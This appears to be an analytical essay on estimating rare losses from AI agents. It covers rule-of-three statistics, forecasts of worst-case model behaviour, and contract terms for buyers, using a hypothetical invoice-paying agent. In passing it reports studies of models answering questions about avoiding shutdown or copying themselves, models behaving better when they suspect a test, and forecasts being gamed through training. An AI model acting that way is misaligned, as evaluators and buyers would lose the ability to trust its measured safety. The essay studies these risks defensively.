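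Trials may also depend on one another. If 100 firms use Agent T for three months without a loss, they have 300 clean months between them, which is enough to rule out a monthly risk above 1%. But if all copies of T fail together, those months count as only three trials, which can rule out only a monthly risk above 63%. Counting invoices instead of months makes the error worse, because a million invoices from honest suppliers contain no attempts at forgery. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, allow for some dependence by giving software a separate probability of failing again immediately after a failure. A buyer can't estimate that probability from a record with no failures.

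Finally, the rule of three puts an upper bound on how often failures happen, but not on how much they cost. Suppose an agent makes a $5,000 mistake in 10% of months, a $50,000 mistake in 1%, a $500,000 mistake in 0.1%, and so on. Each size of mistake adds $500 a month to the expected loss. A hundred months would typically include the two smallest sizes, so the average loss would be about $1,000 a month. A thousand months would bring it to about $1,500, and ten thousand to about $2,000. The average keeps rising until the record is long enough to include the largest possible loss.

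### Can evidence about the design shorten the wait?

Buyers usually know something about a system before they use it, and engineers have developed conservative Bayesian inference to take that knowledge into account cautiously. Ordinary Bayesian methods require a probability for every possible failure rate, which hardly anyone can justify. The conservative method needs much less, such as 90% confidence that the rate is below some low value. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains that the method then considers every set of starting beliefs that fits this statement and uses the one that leads to the most pessimistic conclusion.

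Suppose a buyer has a probability *θ* that Agent T's monthly risk is at most *ε*, and wants to know whether it is below a higher value *p*. The most pessimistic assumption is that a good agent's risk is exactly *ε*, which makes its clean record as unimpressive as possible, and that a bad agent's risk is only just above *p*, which makes it as hard as possible to detect. After *n* clean months, the buyer's confidence that the risk is below *p* is then at least

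*θ*(1 − *ε*)^*n* / [*θ*(1 − *ε*)^*n* + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *p*)^*n*].

Let *p* be the break-even risk of 0.4%, and let *ε* be 0.01%. A buyer who starts 90% confident reaches 95% after 192 trouble-free months, compared with 748 under the rule of three. A buyer who starts at 50% needs 754 months, so a vague good impression of the vendor saves no time. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) makes the same point about driverless cars, where this method could make the necessary testing feasible if confidence is already fairly high.

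Sixteen years is still too long for one firm, but the firm doesn't need to be confident about the whole future at once. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes how this works for aircraft. The Airbus A320 family had made over 62 million flights, while the flight tests before an aircraft's certification might number only a thousand. Those tests can't justify confidence in tens of millions of flights, but together with strong evidence about the design, they can justify flying a few aircraft for six months. If those months are safe, they help to justify another six with a larger fleet. Researchers have since proposed a similar staged approach for driverless cars.

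If a buyer is 90% sure that Agent T has no disastrous flaw, then after one trouble-free year the chance of another is at least 97%, whatever the risk would be if the flaw existed. Under Littlewood and Strigini's rule of thumb, the chance was 52%. Most of the improvement comes from the buyer's initial 90% confidence, so the buyer needs good grounds for it.

A buyer's prior grounds for confidence can't include the clean record, because that would count it twice, and they must apply to the version and use the buyer has in mind. They also have to hold up after a loss. If the buyer who needed 192 clean months had a loss in the last month, the buyer's confidence would fall to 32% or lower.

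AI agents have trouble meeting these conditions. Aircraft engineers can specify what a program must do and check the code against the specification, but nobody can check a large language model that way. And as Navaie argues, no finite set of tests can fully establish the safety of a general-purpose system. Testers might still learn something about failures they haven't seen by measuring how close the system comes to failing. For now, 90% confidence that such a model has no disastrous flaw would be hard to defend.

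It is much easier to be confident about the ordinary software around the model. A programmer can read the code that enforces the $500,000 limit on Agent T's unapproved payments and test it in an afternoon. The limit cuts the possible loss to a tenth, so T is better than S as long as its monthly risk is below 4%, leaving aside the cost of approvals. Ruling out a 4% risk takes 74 clean months, whereas T would need 748 without the limit.

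## Can tests predict failures that they have not produced?

A clean record takes a long time to become convincing, partly because each trial adds little information. If Agent T rejects a forged invoice, the record shows a success whether T was never going to pay or nearly paid. A test that measured how close T came to paying could provide information about failures without producing one.

Such a test is possible with language models because their output is partly random. A model that gets the same improper request a thousand times may refuse 998 times and comply twice. A tester who tried the request once would almost certainly see a refusal, even though the request has a 0.2% chance of working. Some other request may have a 20% chance.

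### Extending a line from the worst results

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these probabilities to forecast the worst input that a system will meet in use. The tester starts by collecting inputs from the same source as the ones the system will later handle, and measures each input's probability *q* of producing the bad output. Each *q* then becomes a risk score, a continuous measure of how close the system came to failing on that input:

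score = −log(−log *q*).

The score uses natural logarithms. It is 0 when *q* is about 37%, rises without limit as *q* approaches 100%, and falls without limit as *q* approaches 0%.

Next the tester ranks the scores. Let *S*(τ) be the share of inputs that score above τ. In a test of 1,000 inputs, *S* is about 1 in 1,000 at the highest score and 1 in 100 at the tenth highest. Jones and colleagues fit a straight line to the ten highest scores,

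log *S*(τ) ≈ *a*τ + *b*,

and extend it to the size of the deployment. If the system will handle a million inputs, they set *S* to one in a million, solve for τ, and turn that score back into a probability.

The straight line is expected because of extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many draws follows one of three patterns. For one of these, the Gumbel distribution, log *S* falls in a straight line at the high end. Jones and colleagues argue informally that risk scores should follow this pattern, but the main support for the line is the accuracy of its forecasts.

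Suppose a firm tests Agent T on 1,000 invoices that it should reject. It finds that one invoice in 100 scores at least −2 and one in 1,000 scores at least −1. The score rises by 1 each time the inputs become ten times rarer, so the line gives these forecasts:

| Share of invoices | Risk score | Chance that T pays | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | −2 | 0.06% | test |
| 1 in 1,000 | −1 | 6.6% | test |
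| 1 in 10,000 | 0 | 37% | forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 69% | forecast |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2 | 87% | forecast |

If all the scores lie on this line, a test that ran each of the 1,000 invoices once would have a 76% chance of showing no wrong payments. A million such invoices would lead to about 270 wrong payments, and T would make a wrong payment on the worst of those invoices 87% of the time.

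The forecast is sensitive to small differences in test results. If the one-in-1,000 invoice had scored −1.5 (a 1.1% chance of payment) instead of −1, the forecast for one in a million would be 37% instead of 87%. The method forecasts only how likely T is to pay a bad invoice, so the firm still has to work out how much the payment would cost.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues' main experiment concerned dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances. For each substance, a version of Claude that doesn't refuse requests wrote 100,000 prompts designed to extract the information. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 of these prompts to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 others, meaning the highest probability that a single prompt would make a Claude model produce a particular harmful sentence.

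Across all these settings, 72% of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value, as did 86% of the forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten.

However, the forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. Since 72% were within a factor of ten, the rest must have been typically off by a factor in the thousands. The average absolute error was still less than two percentage points because most of the probabilities were tiny. But a vendor whose system will handle billions of requests needs to know whether a probability is one in a million or one in a billion.

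The researchers also forecast whether a model would choose harmful actions. They had a Claude model write 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that tell a model, for example, to act as a cheerful medical assistant. Under each prompt, the model answered multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. The line's forecast for the worst system prompt was off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the simpler bell curve. When no prompt in the test had made the harmful answer the likelier one, the errors were 14 and 18 points. The line was therefore only a little better than the bell curve in the cases where a tester most needs a forecast.

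A low forecast risk for the worst input doesn't always mean a deployment is safe, because small probabilities add up across many inputs. If each of 10,000 invoices had a 0.01% chance of fooling T, there would be a 63% chance that at least one succeeded. Jones and colleagues therefore also forecast the chance of at least one harmful reply in a whole deployment, and found that it could be high even when no single prompt was likely to produce one.

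The method would be harder to apply to Agent T than to a chatbot. In most of the experiments, the researchers could calculate the probability of a sentence directly from the model. An agent makes a payment only after many steps, so a tester would have to run the whole task repeatedly. If T had a 0.06% chance of paying a deceptive invoice, it would do so about once in 1,600 runs.

Jones and colleagues tried a version closer to this, sampling 100 or 500 replies to each prompt and counting the harmful ones. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the best prompt would work more than half the time. That is encouraging, but their simulated deployments were at most a thousand times larger than their tests. Predicting failures across a billion requests from a test of 1,000 means extrapolating by a factor of a million.

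### Why the line can miss

Schwarzer and Niekum used this method in their toxic-prompt experiment, where they found the forecast too low for all eleven models. When they fitted the line to a test of 44 prompts, the true worst probability was 5 to 246 times the forecast, depending on the model. These figures overstate the usual error, because each comes from the deployment size at which that model's forecast was worst. Larger models were not consistently easier or harder to forecast.

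Schwarzer and Niekum also worked out mathematically where the errors come from. Part of the error comes from chance in which inputs the test includes. This part follows the same pattern for every model, apart from its scale, and with ten scores it makes the forecast too high on average.

The forecast is too low if the model's scores rise faster than the extrapolated line as inputs get rarer, and too high if they level off. It can also be far too low if the test lacks a rare kind of input that the system will receive in use.

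Suppose one invoice in 10,000 is a near-perfect copy of a genuine one with new bank details, and an agent nearly always pays these copies. A test of 1,000 invoices has a 90% chance of including none of them, while a million invoices will include about a hundred. A line fitted to the results of a test without copies might predict that even the worst of a million invoices has only a 0.2% chance of fooling the agent. A better way of fitting the line would not help, because the agent's results on ordinary invoices contain no information about how it treats the copies.

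A tester can't correct for this just by raising every forecast. Schwarzer and Niekum also tried other scores on the same collection of conversations, such as the length or toxicity of a reply, and those forecasts were too high on average. Those scores seem to have an upper limit, but the line used for forecasting continues past it.

### Training a model to fail predictably

Schwarzer and Niekum suggest changing the model so that its worst failures are easier to forecast. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small pretend test and a large pretend deployment. They forecast the worst deployment scores from the test and adjust the model to reduce the forecast's error. The model's worst failures might still be serious, but a firm that bought it would have a better idea of how bad they could be.

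Researchers tested the new method in two main settings. In the first, a language model had to keep a password secret from users who tried to trick it. The method reduced squared forecast error by a factor of about 60, so the error itself shrank about eightfold. Training the model only to leak less reduced squared error by a factor of less than 6. In the second setting, an agent had to cross a grid while avoiding traps. The method reduced squared error by a factor of 14, and ordinary training to perform better reduced it by a factor of 15, but the new method did better once the researchers also corrected both forecasts for their usual bias.

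Both settings were artificial, and Schwarzer and Niekum designed them so that the original forecast would fail. In the grid, for example, about 0.15% of layouts contained many traps, so a test of 96 layouts usually had none of these, while a deployment of 1,920 had about three. The training could therefore teach the model to handle a rare danger that its designers already knew about, but there is no obvious way for it to do so for a danger that nobody thought to include in the training set.

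On real toxic prompts, a gentler version of the training reduced the forecast's squared error by a factor of 3.2, or the error itself by a little under half. The forecast improved for 33 of 40 new sets of prompts. The language models had at most 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), far fewer than the leading commercial models, and the scores covered only the first word of each reply. The results show that training can change how predictable a model's worst failures are, but they don't yet show that this would work for an agent like T.

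### Looking for failures on purpose

Instead of extrapolating from near misses, a tester can search for inputs that cause the failure and then allow for how rare they are. This is importance sampling. Suppose one invoice in 10,000 is forged, and the tester makes half of a 1,000-invoice test forgeries. Forgeries are then 5,000 times as common in the test as in real life, so each failure on one counts as only 1/5,000 of a failure. If T pays 100 of the 500 forgeries, the estimated failure rate is

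(100 / 1,000) × (1 / 5,000) = 1 in 50,000.

A test of 1,000 ordinary invoices would have missed the problem 98% of the time.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared this approach with one that doesn't need to find any failures. The alternative records a model's internal calculations on ordinary inputs and estimates how often they would reach values that produce the bad output. They tested three very small language models, and the "failure" was just the choice of one particular word or word fragment. They ran each model more than four billion times to measure the true probability of this failure, which was between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They allowed each method only about 65,000 runs.

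Searching for failures gave better estimates than extrapolating from the model's internal calculations, and both beat random testing. But many of the estimates were zero, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's results with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a tester who needs an estimate wouldn't have.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the comparison with a scoring rule that can handle estimates of zero. For the rarest outputs, the search often found no input that produced them, so it estimated the risk as zero. Methods based on the models' internal calculations did better under this rule. A new one was generally best when overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally. An older one, which tends to overestimate, was best when underestimates were penalized much more heavily. A firm that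 could lose $5 million by underestimating a risk, but only the cost of some extra checks by overestimating it, should prefer a method that tends to overestimate.

A search that finds no failures is weak evidence that a model is safe. Wu and Hilton give the extreme example of a model that scrambles its input into a code. We can easily calculate how often a particular code will appear, but finding an input that produces it is practically impossible.

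A successful search is more useful to the buyer of Agent T than any forecast, because it produces an actual forged invoice that the vendor can use to fix the agent. The estimated probability is less trustworthy, because the tester has to know how common each kind of forgery is, and forgers will make more of whichever kind works. Schwarzer and Niekum add that deliberately causing severe failures can be dangerous, even in a test. Avoiding that danger with T means testing a copy that can't send real money.

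The two approaches can also be combined. Jones and colleagues used their forecasts to decide whether to spend a fixed budget on many prompts from a cheap model or fewer from an expensive one. Choosing by forecast was right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that won more often. When the choice made more than a hundredfold difference, choosing by forecast was right 79% of the time.

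### Measuring the floor

Most benchmarks report a model's average success rate, or whether it can succeed at all. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) instead measures how dependably a model succeeds on easy tasks, which the paper calls the model's reliability floor. It tests 18 models on 544 simple questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants.

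The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and variants, they averaged 86%. Part of that drop is expected, since a model with an independent 97% chance of being right on each try would get four in a row right only 89% of the time. But the 86% figure is still more relevant than single-try accuracy for a firm that will give an agent the same kind of task every day.

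This measure can expose a system that only looks dependable, but not a risk like Agent T's. A system that fails one task in a million would almost certainly get a perfect score on 544 questions. By the rule of three, ruling out that failure rate would take about three million tries without a failure. The scores also don't estimate failure rates in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong at least once in four tries.

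The exam also scores all wrong answers the same, and miscounting a mug does no harm. The agent reliability measures of Rabanser and colleagues account for severity, but they too depend on failures that happened during the test.

A floor measure helps most in deciding what to test next. In *Humanity's First Exam*, 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, and extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text. A firm whose agent reads scanned invoices might therefore test altered account numbers and faked letterheads first.

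### When the test differs from the job

All these methods rely on the assumption that a system behaves in tests as it will in use. In *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) doubt that this holds for tests that describe a situation and ask the model what it would do. Such tests give the model a few tidy sentences and a short list of answers. An agent at work has to find the important fact among emails, chat messages and files, and can take many more actions than the test offers.

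A model might correctly answer that it would telephone a supplier whose bank details had changed, but when running as Agent T, it might not notice the change in the fortieth email of the morning. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call their evidence preliminary, but the objection applies directly to the multiple-choice experiment by Jones and colleagues, who warn that the answers might not reflect what a model does in more open-ended situations.

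Recent models also often suspect that they are being tested, and they may behave better when they do. A forecast would then describe only how a model behaves when it suspects a test, and a bigger test of the same kind wouldn't correct the forecast.

### When the measure becomes a target

If buyers start asking for forecasts of tail risk and award contracts to the vendor with the lowest one, vendors will work on lowering their forecasts, and making the agent safer may not be the easiest way to do that.

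Schwarzer and Niekum's experiments show how this can happen without any bad intent. Their usual training includes a safeguard that blocks adjustments that would directly raise a risk score. When they trained without it in the password game and kept the same split between test and deployment inputs, the forecasts became more accurate, with squared error falling from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest chance of a leak rose from about 11% to more than 50%.

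Their first attempt with toxic prompts went wrong in a different way. The chance that a reply would begin with an offensive word fell by dozens of orders of magnitude, and the forecasts improved. But when the researchers gave some of the trained models ordinary requests, most of the replies consisted of asterisks. Their check for unwanted changes to the model covered a different point in the reply, so it did not detect the damage. They don't count these runs as evidence for their method.

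A vendor can also get an overly optimistic forecast by choosing among versions. Suppose it has 20 versions of an agent that are all equally risky, and each forecast has a random error with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude. If the vendor releases the version with the lowest forecast, it will look about 70 times safer than it is, on average. The firm made the same mistake with Agent T's savings, but here the vendor is choosing by a measure that was supposed to prevent it.

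Testing the chosen version again on new inputs, and ignoring the score that got it chosen, fixes that problem. Keeping the inputs secret also makes it harder to train a model on the test. Kelly and colleagues, for example, have published only about 20% of their questions. Secrecy is less effective, however, if a vendor can submit many versions and see each score.

The secrecy of the questions also depends on who holds them. Google wrote this test and holds its private questions, and Google's own models are among the 18 listed.

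Outside checks seem rare in safety research generally. Navaie examined ten papers on AI alignment, and none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. The sample is small, and Navaie was the only rater.

Another defense is to keep changing the test. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Google launched its exam with a three-week public contest offering $50,000 in prizes for new tasks that leading models still fail. New tasks are hard to train for in advance, but they make scores difficult to compare over time. If an agent's score falls, either the agent has become worse or the tasks have become harder, and running the old version of the agent on the new tasks would show which.

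Schwarzer and Niekum recommend checking a trained model with measurements not used in its training. Their password score was based only on the first word of a reply, so a model could have improved its score by leaking the password later in the reply. They therefore sampled 8,064 longer replies from each of several versions of one model. The original version leaked the password in 388 replies, and in 170 of those the leak came only after the first word. The trained version leaked it in none of its replies.

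The buyer can also test the agent on inputs from its own work, which the vendor hasn't seen. In the example, the line predicts that the worst of 100,000 bad invoices will have about a 69% chance of fooling Agent T. Suppose the firm collects the first 100,000 bad invoices it receives, runs them through a copy of T that can't send money, and finds one that succeeds 95% of the time. If the line were right, the chance of finding an invoice that bad would be only about 1%, so the firm should stop trusting the forecast for a million invoices. Running every invoice many times would be expensive, but Jones and colleagues point out that a tester can stop early on inputs that are unlikely to be among the worst.

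## What can a buyer of AI systems write into the contract?

A firm can run its own invoices through a copy of Agent T only if the vendor provides one. The firm should secure the right to a copy in writing before it signs, while the vendor still wants the sale. The contract can also change which agent the vendor prefers to sell.

Suppose one vendor offers both agents and charges 20% of the savings. It earns $24,000 a month from Agent T and $20,000 from Agent S. The fee doesn't depend on losses, so the vendor makes $4,000 more a month by selling T. The firm keeps $80,000 a month with S. It keeps $96,000 with T but bears every loss, which leaves $46,000 on average.

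### Holding back the fee

The firm could hold back a year of T's fees, or $288,000, and keep the money if a loss occurs. With a 1% monthly chance of a loss, the vendor's expected penalty is $2,880 a month. That is less than the extra $4,000, so the vendor still prefers to sell T. To make the vendor indifferent, the firm would have to hold back

$4,000 / 0.01 = $400,000,

or about 17 months of fees.

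The firm can't do this calculation in practice, because it doesn't know that the chance is 1%. But it can set a sensible penalty without knowing. The vendor takes a fifth of the savings, so the contract could make it pay a fifth of any loss, which is $1 million here. If the monthly chance of a loss is *p*, the vendor then prefers T only when

$4,000 > *p* × $1,000,000,

which means when *p* is below 0.4%. The firm now gets four fifths of the savings and bears four fifths of the loss, so its own break-even point is also 0.4%. A vendor that knows the chance is 0.3% will offer T, and a vendor that knows it is 1% will offer S. The firm still has to guess how large a loss could be. If the forged invoices could come to $50 million, the penalty has to be $10 million.

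The vendor may also lose future business. Suppose the firm signs for two years but can leave after the first loss and keep the $288,000. The vendor can then expect about $453,000 from T and $480,000 from S, so it prefers to sell S. With a one-year contract, the two agents are worth almost the same to the vendor. A longer contract therefore makes the penalty more effective, unless the vendor can easily replace a customer. But it also ties the firm to its agent even if a competitor soon offers a better one.

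Holding money back costs the vendor something even when nothing goes wrong. A vendor that borrows at 10% a year pays $2,400 a month in interest while it waits for $288,000. With S, the firm would hold back $240,000, and the interest would be $2,000 a month. The $400 difference is too small to change the vendor's choice, but the vendor will probably try to recover the interest through a higher fee, even on the safe agent.

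Foster and Young's proof that penalties can't separate skilled fund managers from imitators applies less here, because it relies on fairly priced bets and T's bet is a bad one. Two practical problems are more serious. The firm may return the money at the end of the contract, then discover the forged invoices at its next audit. The vendor may also blame the firm's own settings, as Amazon did after the Kiro outage. The contract can reduce both problems by letting the firm hold the money until after an audit, and by defining a loss as money paid to a false supplier, whoever configured the agent.

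### Promises to pay

The firm could accept a warranty or an indemnity instead of holding money. A warranty is a promise that some statement about the product is true, and an indemnity is a promise to cover a particular kind of loss. Standard software contracts commonly cap the vendor's total liability at about a year's fees and exclude lost profits and other indirect losses. Large AI vendors often make an exception for copyright claims, but that exception wouldn't cover a loss from a forged invoice.

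For Agent T, a cap of one year's fees is $288,000, the same amount as in the first held-back-fee contract, so it doesn't change the vendor's choice for the same reason. It is also worth less to the firm, which would have to claim the money instead of keeping it.

Removing the cap may not help if the vendor is small. A startup with $300,000 in the bank can promise to cover a $5 million loss, but it can't pay more than it has. Its expected penalty is at most $3,000 a month, so it still prefers T. An insurer could cover the rest of the loss for a premium.

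The main value of a warranty can be what it reveals about past losses. The firm could ask the vendor to state that no customer has lost more than $100,000 through the agent. A vendor that knows of such a loss must disclose it, refuse to sign, or lie, and the firm can treat a refusal as a warning. Vendors prefer to add "to our knowledge", which gives their sales departments a reason not to ask the support staff about losses. The firm can accept those words if the vendor also warrants that it has asked its engineers and support staff and checked the records of former customers.

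### Logs, incidents and model changes

If nobody knows about T's flaw, a penalty gives the vendor a reason to look for it, but the firm also needs information that could reveal it, and most of that information is outside the firm. At the rates in the earlier near-miss example, one firm has only a 39% chance of a near miss in a year, while a vendor's 100 customers would together have about four near misses and one loss every month.

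The firm should ask for a regular count of losses and near misses at all current and former customers, along with the number of customers. The count can leave out names if the vendor is concerned about confidentiality. The vendor could keep the count low by recording only confirmed losses, and the penalty gives it more reason to do so, because every incident it admits may cost it money. The contract could let the vendor keep the held-back fees if it reports a flaw before anyone loses money.

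The firm should also refuse any term that stops it from telling other buyers about a loss. If 100 firms use T and their losses are independent, the first loss will come after about a month on average. The other 99 firms can protect themselves if they hear about it.

The US General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for federal agencies, has already put several of these rights into a contract clause on large language models, which took effect on October 19, 2026. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) examines the clause from a private buyer's point of view. For AI agents, the clause requires a summary of the steps the agent took, the sources it retrieved and the access human reviewers had. The vendor has to provide this only to the extent that the system performs and records those functions, so the summary will contain little if the agent keeps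 few records. Zava suggests requesting one such summary during the pilot and checking what is missing.

The clause also requires the vendor to report certain harmful changes within seven days of identifying them, including changes that weaken the model's guardrails or behavioral constraints. The delay matters little for Agent T, since a week of exposure costs about $12,000 on average. The bigger problem is that the seven days begin only when the vendor identifies the change, and a vendor that drops the telephone check on new bank details to save time may never realize that it has weakened anything. The firm could address this by listing the checks it depends on and requiring the vendor to get approval before removing any of them.

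When the vendor replaces a model, it must make "reasonable efforts" to let the government use the old and new versions side by side, for at least 30 days after a major change and 15 after a minor one. Zava warns that this wording doesn't guarantee access. If another company makes the underlying model, the vendor only has to pass on that company's notice within five business days and make its best efforts to provide the successor.

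The firm would learn little about rare losses, even in a full 30 days, if it only watched the new version work. The time is useful if the firm already has difficult cases to run, such as planted forgeries and altered account numbers, and tools to run them with. Zava notes that Anthropic gave developers 61 days' notice that one of its Claude models would retire on November 30, 2026, and that OpenAI had scheduled its evaluation tools to shut down the same day. A firm that tested Claude with OpenAI's tools would have had to replace both at once.

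### Limits on what the agent can do

The $500,000 monthly limit on unapproved payments to new suppliers is the strongest term in the running example, because it works even if nobody knows the chance of a loss. It also makes the other terms more affordable. A fifth of a $500,000 loss is $100,000, about four months of T's fees, which even a small vendor could set aside.

A limit of $50,000 on each payment would not stop a forger who sends 100 invoices, so the contract also needs a limit on the monthly total. A forger could also submit a small, genuine-looking bill first to become an "existing supplier" before sending the large ones. The firm can prevent this by treating any supplier with new bank details as a new supplier.

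The firm's bank or payment software should block any spending above the $500,000 limit. A vendor's promise that the agent will stay within the limit depends on the agent behaving as intended, and the firm wants the limit for the cases when it doesn't. PocketOS lost its database for a day because its agent found an access token with broad permissions, and no promise about the agent's behavior would have changed what the token allowed.

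A staged rollout might raise the limit from $100,000 a month for the first three months to $500,000 for the next year and $5 million after that. If T keeps its 1% chance of a maximum loss, the expected loss is $1,000 a month in the first stage, $5,000 in the second and $50,000 in the third. Almost all the danger comes in the last stage, so raising the limit whenever nothing has gone wrong only postpones it. T would pass the first two stages without a loss 86% of the time.

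The contract should therefore tie each increase to new evidence, such as T's results on planted forgeries, and not just to time without a loss. A vendor paid by volume will want to expand quickly, and so may a payments manager with a savings target, so the contract should also give someone else at the firm the final decision on each increase.

### Two vendors in place of one

A firm can also divide the work. Suppose it gives half its payments to Agent T and half to another vendor's agent that is equally risky, and each can lose at most $2.5 million. The expected loss is still $50,000 a month. But if the agents fail independently, the chance of losing the full $5 million in a single month falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000. The first loss also tends to come sooner, after about 50 months instead of 100, and costs half as much. The firm then has another agent already running that could take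 over the work.

Hatmi recommends spreading AI systems across vendors and layers of an organization, partly because a firm can do it within weeks. This reduced worst-case exposure by only about 15% in Hatmi's simulation, where unmanaged AI raised worst-case losses by 56%. Requiring employees to form their own judgment before they consult the AI reduced losses more, but Hatmi expects the necessary changes to people's work to take months.

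The second agent could instead check the first. If it catches nine in ten of the forgeries that fool T, the monthly chance of a loss falls to 0.1% and T is worth $115,000 a month, minus the cost of the checker. But if the two agents share a weakness and the checker catches only half, the chance falls only to 0.5%, and T is worth $95,000 a month, which is less than S even if the checker is free.

Different brand names are poor evidence that two agents fail independently, since most agent products run on one of three families of models. The contract should name the model each agent runs on and require the vendor to give notice if it changes. Otherwise the firm could pay two vendors for what is nearly the same system. The firm should also test both agents on the same planted forgeries and count how many both miss.

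### Scoring the bids

When several vendors compete, the rule the buyer uses to score their offers can decide the winner. Suppose the firm has three options: S, T without limits, and T with the $500,000 limit and an approver who costs $10,000 a month and catches every forgery above that limit.

| Offer | Average on a clean record | Worst possible month | Average minus expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
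| Agent S | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Agent T, no limit | $120,000 | −$4,880,000 | $70,000 |
| Agent T, limit and approver | $110,000 | −$390,000 | $105,000 |

Each rule leads to a different choice. A buyer that compares averages will choose T without limits, which is the worst option. A buyer that compares worst cases will choose S, but would do so even if T had a one-in-a-million chance of a loss. The worst case also depends on which disasters somebody has thought of, and a person with enough imagination can think of one for S. A buyer that compares the worst *recorded* months will make the same mistake as one that compares averages, because T's worst month on a clean record is $120,000.

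Subtracting the expected loss gives the right answer if the firm has a reasonable estimate of *p*. A bidder should supply that estimate only if it has something at stake. The firm could ask each bidder for two prices, one with no penalty and one in which the vendor pays a fifth of any loss. A vendor that knows T's odds needs about $10,000 a month more to accept the penalty without the limit, while the vendor of S needs almost nothing more. A vendor that knows nothing about its tail risk, or expects to go bankrupt before paying, will also ask for almost nothing more, so a small difference between the two prices is reassuring only if the vendor has tested its agent and has money to lose.

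With the limit in place, the firm can use a rougher estimate of the monthly chance of a loss. T with the limit and the approver beats S as long as that chance is below 2%, so a firm that thinks it is between 0.1% and 1.5% can choose that setup without narrowing the range.

### What public buyers require

The general US rules come from a White House budget office memorandum, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), known as M-25-22. It instructs federal agencies to put rights to regular testing and monitoring into their AI contracts. It applies to solicitations issued from the end of September 2025 and excludes national security systems and common commercial products that merely contain some AI, such as word processors.

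Agencies must choose the data for their independent evaluations themselves. The data should resemble what the system will handle in use, and the vendor should not have access to it. This makes it harder for the vendor to train its system for the test. But a realistic sample may contain no forgeries, so an agency that wants to learn about tail risk should add a second test with many forgeries and keep the results separate.

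The memorandum also encourages agencies to require that a new version meet performance standards before it goes into use, or that the vendor return to the old version if it doesn't. It encourages pay for performance too, but warns agencies to check that their measures reflect what they want. A bonus for monthly savings would fail that check with Agent T. The memorandum says agencies should consider a system's effectiveness, risks and running costs when they review its value. These are the inputs to the third scoring rule, but the memorandum gives no method for combining them. It contains no term that holds back fees or makes vendors share losses.

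A later White House memorandum requires vendors to supply documents describing a model's training, the steps taken to reduce its risks, and its scores on accuracy and bias tests, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *White House Releases New Guidance Expanding Federal AI Oversight*. Agent T would still score well on the accuracy tests.

GSA's clause is stronger on testing. Zava explains that the government may run automated tests on the system in the form its staff use, which could reveal a dangerous setting that a test of the model alone would miss. The government can also suspend a model at any time, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). An earlier draft allowed suspension only until the vendor had dealt with the problem. A vendor must report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours, and the clause overrides conflicting terms in the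 vendor's standard contract, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. Few private firms could get a large AI company to accept such terms.

The clause is less strict about what a vendor must pay. If the government ends a contract for cause, the vendor owes at most 25% of the affected order for the cost of shutting the system down. The cap does not apply to other losses, such as those from the forged invoices. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that the June 2026 redraft added the cap after vendors had objected to the first version. The redraft also required the government to give the vendor written notice and a chance to fix the problem before termination. GSA issued the final clause as a temporary departure from its usual regulations, and formal rulemaking is still to come.

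Much of the public argument over the clause concerned a requirement for "unbiased AI principles", most of which GSA removed, rather than rare losses (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). The Pentagon's October 2026 guidance on buying AI also supports President Trump's directives on truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, according to *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026).

Public buyers in the European Union can use voluntary model clauses for AI. The 2025 version covers areas such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight, but leaves payment and liability to the rest of the contract. British procurement guidance from the same year offers departments optional questions about bidders' use of AI. The answers can show that a supplier plans to use an agent, but not how much the agent could lose.

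### Who can afford these terms?

Demanding terms can shut out the vendors a buyer would most like to attract. The contractors' association PSC (2026) asked GSA to phase in its clause and reduce compliance burdens that could fall unevenly. Another industry group told Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, that parts of the final version could still discourage technology companies from selling to the government. Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the rule, and Will reports that Microsoft and Nvidia also had major objections. Large vendors evidently don't see such rules as an advantage, although they can spread the cost of lawyers and testing over many more customers than small ones can.

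The held-back fee can burden a startup more than a large company. A startup that must set aside $1 million for each of 20 customers needs $20 million. If it borrows at 10%, it pays $100,000 a year in interest per customer, more than a third of its $288,000 fee. A large company that borrows at 5% pays half as much, and may have the cash already, so the startup could lose the bid even if its agent is safer.

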